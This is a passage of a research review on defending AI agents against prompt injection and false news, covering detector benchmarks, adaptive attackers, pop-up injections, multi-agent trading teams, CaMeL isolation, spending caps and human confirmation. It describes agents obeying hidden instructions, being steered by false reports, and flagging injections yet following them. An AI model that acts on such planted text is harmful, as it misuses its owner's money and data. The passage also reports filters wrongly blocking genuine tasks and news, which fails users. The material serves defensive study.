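Chen and colleagues asked 16 existing models whether each of 18,350 test pages contained an injection. They also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on separate pairs. The table shows the results for BrowseSafe-Guard and eight of the existing models when they received each page's HTML.

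| Detector | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3% | 98% | 1.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92.1% | 90% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.1% | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.3% | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.0% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 98% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.5% | 98% | 66.9% |
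| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 11% | 1.4% |

The shares of attacks caught are approximations calculated from the other published scores. Fable 5.1's figures exclude the pages it refused to classify, which were 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones. If refusals count as alarms, its false-positive rate rises to 23.6%. The eight models not in the table were 54–89% accurate.

GPT-6 Astra missed few attacks but wrongly flagged one clean page in seven. Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer clean pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks. Llama 3.1 8B had a low false-positive rate only because it hardly flagged anything.

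BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection. All the scores may also overstate performance on unfamiliar attacks, because the benchmark could not include any injection that the original classifier, the phrase search and the voting models all missed.

A model can recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues also had 15 of the models carry out ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. An agent may therefore need a separate check before it reads a page, even if its own model is good at spotting attacks.

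### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

A detector usually gives each item a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can stop more attacks, but it also blocks more genuine items. At a false-positive rate of 5%, an agent that receives 500 genuine items a day loses 25. Comparing two defences by attack success alone favours whichever blocks more, so a fair comparison sets both to the same false-positive rate.

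BrowseSafe-Guard's results depend heavily on its threshold. When it received pages in Markdown, a simplified text format, it caught about 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean pages. A stricter threshold cut the false-positive rate to 0.9%, but the detector then caught only about 84% of attacks. On 500 clean pages a day, the stricter threshold would reduce false alarms from 37 to four or five. With HTML, the detector caught about 97% of attacks at a similarly low false-positive rate, which is further evidence that a page's structure helps to expose injections.

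*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. The tests covered emails, tables and code (BIPIA), the records that an office or banking assistant retrieves (AgentDojo), and customer-service databases (τ-bench). The table shows the share of injections that four of the detectors caught.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
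| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Someone who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack on AgentDojo. Liu traced this discrepancy to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 BIPIA examples. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text resembling the output of agents' tools, did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between those benchmarks and the training data that was checked. The form of the training examples seems to matter more than the particular attacks in them. PIGuard had seen most of Liu's τ-bench attacks in training, but as short prompts, and it caught them no more often than attacks it had never seen.

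False alarms were more predictable. Detectors that often flagged harmless tool output on AgentDojo also tended to do so on τ-bench, though their behaviour on ordinary prose did not predict this well. At its normal threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, including one that only confirmed a password update. Because one false alarm can stop a whole task, this would have blocked 59.8% of tasks.

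A false-positive rate also means little without its unit. Some detectors split a document into overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document split into 402 windows. With a 1% false-positive rate per window, the chance of wrongly flagging the document is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰² ≈ 98%

A detector's test results also depend on which harmless items are included. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data wrongly flagged about a third of harmless messages on security-related subjects. They chose these messages to be difficult, so the rate doesn't apply to a typical feed, but an agent that follows cybersecurity news would meet many like them.

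### When the attacker adapts

Liu's detection rates and those in BrowseSafe++ come from fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues also built an attacker that revises an injection after seeing how the agent responds, for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.5–4.0% of tasks against seven agents. After revision, they succeeded on 30.7% against Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the other five.

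Putting BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one of these agents, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, slowed the attacker down.

| Measure | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack success, original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

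The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, so a test with fixed attacks would have made it look close to a solution. It also caused about one in 15 of the user's ordinary tasks to fail. The seven agents didn't include GPT-6 Astra or the newest Claude models, which may resist injections better.

Agents that look at screenshots did worse in a November benchmark, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It has 360 pages with pop-ups that make ordinary-looking requests but lead to something the attacker controls. The paper tested two kinds of agent, both using a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Without a defence, the attack achieved its goal in 92.0% of runs when the agent received only screenshots, and in 89.3% when it also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

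Most defences barely changed these rates, even when the attacker didn't know about the defence. SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, did best and lowered the rates to 24.3% and 15.9%, but they rose to 78.3% and 80.6% once the attacker adapted to it. Across all the defences (10 for one kind of agent and 11 for the other), adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their attack pages. It stopped every fixed attack, but its false-positive rate on legitimate pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the other, probably because malicious and legitimate pop-ups look very similar. The zero attack success rate is therefore not much of an achievement, since the retrained detector would also block many genuine sign-in requests and notices.

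### Why the text may not show that a report is false

A false news report can look just like a genuine one. For example, false and genuine reports of a factory fire can have the same style, kind of source and urgency. Wang and Saxena consider a filter that examines one report at a time, using only its text. When the reports match this closely, the filter can't catch more of the false ones without also blocking about as many more of the genuine ones, as with the identical cold-store readings. Their trading tests support this, because one false claim needed signs of credibility to succeed, and those signs also appear in genuine breaking news.

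The argument depends on how closely the false report resembles a true one, so a filter could still catch a careless fake that misspells the company's name or gives an impossible date. It also applies only to filters that judge one item by its text before anyone has verified it. A filter built on a language model can draw on its training, but that helps only with old hoaxes, such as the Associated Press tweet that Gemini recognised.

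The argument also doesn't cover a defence that can compare the report with other evidence. Wang and Saxena think GPT-4o resisted invented technical indicators because the real ones in its context contradicted them, but GPT-5 also had real indicators and was often misled. If the report is about a sudden event, such as an arrest or a fire, the market data may contain nothing to compare it with.

Wang and Saxena propose getting the missing information by checking who issued a report or by looking for agreement between independent sources, but they tested neither method. They did test an arrangement in which three analyst agents reported to an aggregator, which passed a summary to the trader. This cut the attack success rate from 75% to 9%, but all three analysts read the same feed, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

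### What a signature proves

A digital signature can show where an item came from. The publisher computes the signature from the text and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes the text, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text.

A valid signature doesn't show that the text is true. In Wang and Saxena's words, "a signature binds origin, not truth." A company can sign a misleading statement, and a thief can sign anything with a stolen key. If the Associated Press's Twitter account had signed its posts automatically, the false tweet of 2013 would have had a valid signature, because it came from the real account. If signing had required a key stored somewhere the hackers couldn't reach, the lack of a valid signature would have exposed the tweet.

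Wang and Saxena suggest that trading agents act only on claims signed by the relevant issuer, such as a company statement tied to an official filing with the US securities regulator. A post signed only by the unknown account that wrote it wouldn't qualify. This rule would stop outsiders from faking company announcements, but they note that the infrastructure for it doesn't exist yet.

C2PA is a technical standard for attaching signed records to content, and *AI Identity* (2026) reports that OpenAI already uses it to label images from DALL·E 3. A programme launched in 2026 tests whether different companies' publishing and verification tools work together. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes extending the standard so that web pages also carry signed references to their sources, which would let an agent trace a claim to a primary source. A page could also declare that a person had supervised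 its writing. But the signature would prove only who made the declaration, so a content farm could sign a false one.

The same problem arises when agents send each other messages. *PCM* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 and states facts to justify it. A signature identifies the sender but doesn't show that the sender's claims are true. PCM therefore attaches another party's signed records of the relevant events. This is stronger evidence than a signature alone, but it works only for events that someone else has recorded.

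The check also has to happen in software outside the model. A line in an article that names its source is just text, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source can change how much weight a model gives a message even when nothing authenticates the claim.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose two outlets each wrongly report a certain kind of event 2% of the time. If they check the facts separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 0.04% of the time. If the second outlet copies the first, both will be wrong 2% of the time, so the second report adds no evidence.

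Copying is common in real news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most matches in a labelled sample were stories from news agencies, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated material. The true share of copied articles is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles would often have included only one of a story's copies.

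The researchers then showed language models false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. Each model received one report, three identical reports from different outlets, or the same three with a note that they all came from one source. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with note |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
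| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash already believed almost any single report, so it had little room to get worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to follow the note perfectly, but it also rejected every true claim that came with the note. It had accepted a single report 64% of the time, and three copies of one report should be just as convincing, so it was treating the note as a warning instead of counting sources.

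Rewording can make copies look more independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims when given three identical reports, and 100% when the three reports were worded differently. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites similar evidence that paraphrased repetition can persuade a model more than distinct documents. It also describes this problem in medicine, where several papers with different text may report the same clinical trial.

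A more promising approach is to remove the copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles, used software to group reports that seemed to come from the same source, and showed the model only one report from each group. The next table shows the share of false claims accepted.

| Model | All reports | One per group, exact copies | One per group, reworded copies | One per group, disguised copies |
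|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| phi4 | 57–67% | 9% | 14% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56–62% | 7% | 9% | 25% |

The attacker designed the disguised copies to look like independent reporting. Removing copies made phi4 accept 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims and Llama 10 points fewer. Removal can't help much with a model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which usually accepts a claim after the first report it reads.

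The grouping software was good at recognising rewrites by a language model, and wrongly linked only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognised only 17% of the pairs of articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists tend to add new names and figures. Ordinary news can therefore appear to have more independent support than it does.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) explains why better software can't fully solve this. If the same set of texts could have come from one source or from several, an agent can't tell which from the texts alone. This is similar to Wang and Saxena's limit on judging a single report, and an agent may need outside records to establish that sources are independent as well as that their reports are true. Sources that don't copy each other can still agree to publish the same lie, and Metales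 and colleagues found no defence against that.

### What a true first report loses

Genuine news often starts with a single source, so an agent that requires a second source will have to wait for one. An agent that requires a signature will ignore a true but unsigned report from a witness or a reporter.

Metales and colleagues tested a rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources. In a simulated stream where half of the true claims had only one source, the rule rejected exactly that half. When 80% of true claims had one source, it accepted only 22% of all true claims.

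Requiring two sources blocked much of the true news, and it also let through 57% of the false claims that an attacker had copied ten times. A single copy that the software failed to recognise counted as a second source. The software recognised each copy 92% of the time, so the chance of missing at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

These losses are hard to see in an average false-positive rate. Suppose 20 of the 500 genuine items that an agent receives each day are urgent, unconfirmed reports. A filter that blocks all 20 and five routine items has a false-positive rate of 5%, the same as one that blocks 25 routine items and no urgent reports. For a trading agent, the first filter removes most of the reason for reading the news. Wang and Saxena therefore want defenders to measure false positives on realistic news, and to publish the attack success rate across a range of false-positive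 rates instead of at a single favourable one.

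## What limits the harm when detection fails?

Even a good detector misses some hostile items. When Anthropic improved the safeguards on its browser extension, an adaptive attacker still succeeded in 1.4% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. The company said that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk. How much such a rate matters depends on what a successful item can do. A rough estimate is:

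expected loss = n × p × L

Here n is the number of hostile items that reach the agent, p is the share that mislead it, and L is the average loss per successful attack. If 100 hostile items reach the agent in a year and 2% mislead it, the owner can expect two successful attacks. Together they would cost $10,000 if the average loss is $5,000, or $1,000 if it is $500.

Detection lowers p. An owner can also lower L by restricting what the agent may do in response to any one item, which doesn't require knowing which items are false. Bounded updates and memory rollback serve a similar purpose in systems that learn.

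### Dividing the decision among several agents

Wang and Saxena tested whether a team of agents resists false reports better than one agent. They compared a single trading agent with three kinds of team on eight stocks, with 200 attacked runs for each arrangement. Every team ended with the same trader.

In the chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, which advised the trader. In another team, analysts covering company finances, price patterns and market mood reported to an aggregator, which summarized their reports for the trader. In the peer debate, three analysts formed their own views and exchanged them over two rounds, and the trader then read the whole discussion.

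| Arrangement | Attack success, compared with the single agent's usual decision | Attack success, compared with the team's own usual decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 75% | – |
| Peer debate | 74% | 84% |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Separate analysts and an aggregator | 9% | 10% |

Wang and Saxena calculated the last column because a team that rarely trades could look resistant without filtering anything. The aggregator's rate hardly changed, so its low score does not come from trading less overall.

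Debate failed because the analysts repeated the false report to one another until it looked like a consensus, and the trader acted on their agreement. In the chain and aggregator teams, the false story also appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, but the trader received a cautious summary and usually declined to act on it. Concrete false claims changed the single agent's decision every time, but changed the decisions of the chain and the aggregator only 12% of the time.

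Wang and Saxena proposed five defences but measured only one, the aggregator. On ordinary news it made the same decision as the single agent for all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was a trade. So the test doesn't show whether the team would act on a true report of an arrest. The extra model calls also add delay.

How a team of agents is set up also affects how much harm an attack does. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, simulated one month of trading in Apple shares. One of the team's three analysts read social media posts, and an attacker supplied relentlessly negative ones. The table shows how much the attack changed the month's return when 75% of the posts that analyst read came from the attacker.

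| Arrangement | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | −5.4 points | −4.7 points |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −4.4 points | −6.1 points |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −1.4 points | −1.9 points |
| One coordinator for good news, one for bad | −1.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Three coordinators with overlapping evidence | −0.8 points | −0.7 points |

Sua and colleagues conclude that the single agent is the most fragile arrangement with both models, but in their own figures the basic Qwen team lost more than the single Qwen agent under this heavy attack. The teams that had to compare opposing evidence did best. These results cover one stock over one month, with an attacker who never adapted.

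Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested four team structures on Bitcoin and four large US companies over 61 trading days. They measured how often an attack made the system buy on days when it would not otherwise have bought. With GPT-4.1, the rate was 70.2% for a single agent and 29.1–48.1% for the teams. With Qwen3 models, the teams helped less, lowering the rate from 87.9% to 60.1–82.2%.

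One of these teams decided by majority vote among three analysts. When false news reached one analyst, the GPT-4.1 team made 0.7% of the sales the attacker wanted but 44.2% of the purchases. On 44.6% of the relevant days, at least one of the other analysts already wanted to buy, so the misled analyst could complete a majority. When the attack reached two analysts, the rate rose to 68.7%. Voting therefore protects a team only while the misled analysts are a minority and the others agree.

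A team of agents can also fail at its last step. In a separate test, the attacker tampered with the input to the risk manager, which made the final decision, and succeeded on 95.5–98.9% of the relevant days regardless of what the other agents had concluded. This attack required internal access to the system, which someone who can only publish false news doesn't have.

Na and colleagues conclude that no structure is inherently safe. They also find that whether an attack changes decisions doesn't reliably show how much money it loses. The attack on the risk manager cost a $100,000 portfolio an average of $43 per attempt, and the typical successful attempt cost nothing.

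### Keeping outside text away from the controls

Another approach prevents outside text from choosing the agent's tools or adding steps to its task. The best-known design, CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), divides the work between two models and a program that connects them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the notes of a meeting and email the summary to Priya. CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

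1. A planning model reads the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, gets a summary and sends it to Priya.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gives the notes to a second model, which writes the summary but can't use any tools.
3. The software records where the summary came from and who may read it. Before sending the email, it checks whether the owner's rules allow Priya to receive this content.

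If the notes contain a hidden order to email a stranger, the planning model never receives it and the second model can't carry it out. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the hidden text can change only the value of a variable, here the wording of the summary. But if the program took Priya's address from the notes, an attacker could change that too, so the check in the third step still matters.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up, without the optional rules about who may receive what.

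| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL inside each agent | CaMeL across the whole team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In each of the few attacks that got past the individual version, one agent included outside text in its request to another, and the second agent trusted the whole request. The team version prevents this by sending instructions and outside data separately.

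Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score without CaMeL may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. The zeros for the team version are stronger evidence, because its protection depends on software tracking outside data correctly rather than on a model recognising an attack. However, the current software can miss some indirect effects.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, putting CaMeL inside each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. The team version lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for those two models. Many failures occurred because the agent had fixed its plan before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step when the data showed that one was needed. This is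 a serious drawback on a live feed, where agents often need to act because something unexpected has happened.

The overhead is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan must cover whatever might appear there. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that such plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for simpler office tasks. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but this counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. The figure for the same tasks was 28% on a single attempt. The protected agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one.

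### Why this stops orders better than false facts

CaMeL fixes the list of possible actions, but outside data can still determine which ones the agent takes. Suppose a trading agent plans to sell a company's shares if its chief executive has been arrested, and to hold them otherwise. An instruction hidden in the data to buy another company's shares has no effect, because the plan contains no such step. But a false report of an arrest triggers the sale, just as a true one would.

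Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried two extra checks, one that compared the model's observations with the page's underlying code and another that used a second model. Neither reliably stopped false observations from steering the agent.

The design still restricts the attacker to actions already in the plan. The owner can inspect those actions in advance and set a limit on each.

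### Limiting the size of an action

Wang and Saxena propose that the evidence an agent needs should depend on the action it would take, rather than on the claim it is acting on. A small trade might need only one report, while a large one might need a signed company statement or confirmation from an independent source. The table describes this and other limits.

| Limit | How it works | Status |
|---|---|---|
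| Stronger evidence for larger actions | The agent needs better support as its order grows | Proposed |
| Cap on each unconfirmed item | One report can move only a set share of the account | Proposed |
| Smaller actions under uncertainty | The order shrinks as confidence in the source falls | Proposed |
| Separate account or spending limit | The agent can reach only a set amount of money | In commercial use |
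| Restricted types of action | The agent can trade but cannot transfer certain assets | In commercial use |

Suppose the owner lets one unconfirmed item move at most 10% of the $20,000 available to the agent in Wang and Saxena's financial test:

0.10 × $20,000 = $2,000

Without a limit, each false report of good news made the agent buy about $16,000 of shares. If the shares then fell by 5%, the owner would lose about $800 without the limit and $100 with it.

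The cap might not change the attack success rate, which counts a forced purchase of $2,000 the same as one of $16,000. A fair test would therefore have to measure money at risk. The cap would also have to treat reports of the same event as one item, or ten copies of a false story could lead the agent to commit the whole account.

The cap can increase losses when the news is true. Suppose the agent owns $16,000 of shares when an unconfirmed but accurate report of fraud appears, and the price later falls by 30%. Selling everything at once would avoid a loss of $4,800. With the cap, the agent could sell only $2,000 of shares at first, and the owner would lose $4,200 on the rest if no confirmation came before the price fell.

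Commercial products already have simpler limits. Robinhood gives each agent a separate account and offers a virtual credit card with a monthly limit, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*. Customers can choose to require their approval only for purchases above a certain amount, which is a basic way to demand more evidence for larger actions. Finder reports that Robinhood's agents can trade cryptocurrency but can't transfer or lend it.

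These limits protect money the agent can't access more than money it can. Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reports that customers can disable an agent instantly, but that Robinhood acknowledges they could lose their entire investment.

A limit on each account does not prevent many agents from making the same mistake. Eight agents that each buy $2,000 of shares move as much money as one that buys $16,000. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which every agent received the same misleading commentary. When all the traders were LLM agents, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its baseline.

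One misled agent can also affect others that never saw the false report. Wang and Saxena point out that the misled agent's sales lower the price, which may lead other agents to sell. A cap on trades based on unconfirmed news wouldn't restrain those agents, because they are responding to a real price.

### Asking a person to confirm

Human confirmation works only if the reviewer can tell what an action will do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy detailed invoices into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so if the confirmation prompt shows only those details, the reviewer can't tell that the file contains detailed invoices.

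Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about requests like this, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
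| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information more than halved the share of unsafe requests that reviewers approved, but those with the best prompt still approved almost a quarter. Compared with reviewers who saw the short description, they also took twice as long and refused more legitimate requests. The advantage of the summary over the full log is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points but the true difference could plausibly be zero.

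The study tested forbidden actions, not false news. If an agent proposes selling $16,000 of shares because of an arrest, the reviewer understands the consequence. To make a good decision, the reviewer also needs to know whether the arrest happened, and may have no better source than the agent.

Real reviewers also face far more than 12 decisions. If an agent made 200 trades a day, a rough average based on Robinhood's early figures, reviewing them all at 33 seconds each would take its owner nearly two hours. Reviewing only the largest 5% would take less than six minutes.

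Too many approval requests can make people stop checking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish work, so software shouldn't treat it as evidence of trust. It suggests saving extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

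A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) showed that asking a reviewer about everything can be less safe than asking selectively. The result follows from an assumption that reviewers become less reliable as their workload grows. Turan did not measure this decline in real people, so an owner can't use the simulation to determine how many requests are too many.

### Choosing a safe fallback

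An agent also needs a fallback for when evidence is missing or a feed looks wrong. Hossain and colleagues' software classifies actions as allowed, forbidden or, when it lacks the records to decide, undecided. In their test, it blocked both forbidden and undecided actions. For one agent, this cut the share of runs with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, while slightly reducing legitimate work.

That test covered missing records of the agent's own actions. No published test appears to measure a fallback for an agent whose news or sensor feed looks suspicious. For example, a trading agent might stop opening new positions, alert its owner, and leave its existing stop-loss orders in place.

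Frequent false alarms would make even a pause disruptive. The monitor in the earlier example raised about three alarms a day, of which only 9% were real. If the agent paused for an hour after each one, it would be idle for about three hours a day, mostly because of false alarms. An attacker could also stop the agent from working just by making its feed look suspicious.

Pausing can do the most harm when alarming data is true. If an agent running a cold store ignored rising temperature readings because they might be false, a real breakdown could spoil the food. A better fallback would be to keep the cooling on and ask someone to check a separate thermometer. If the readings were false, the owner would lose only a little electricity and the time spent checking.
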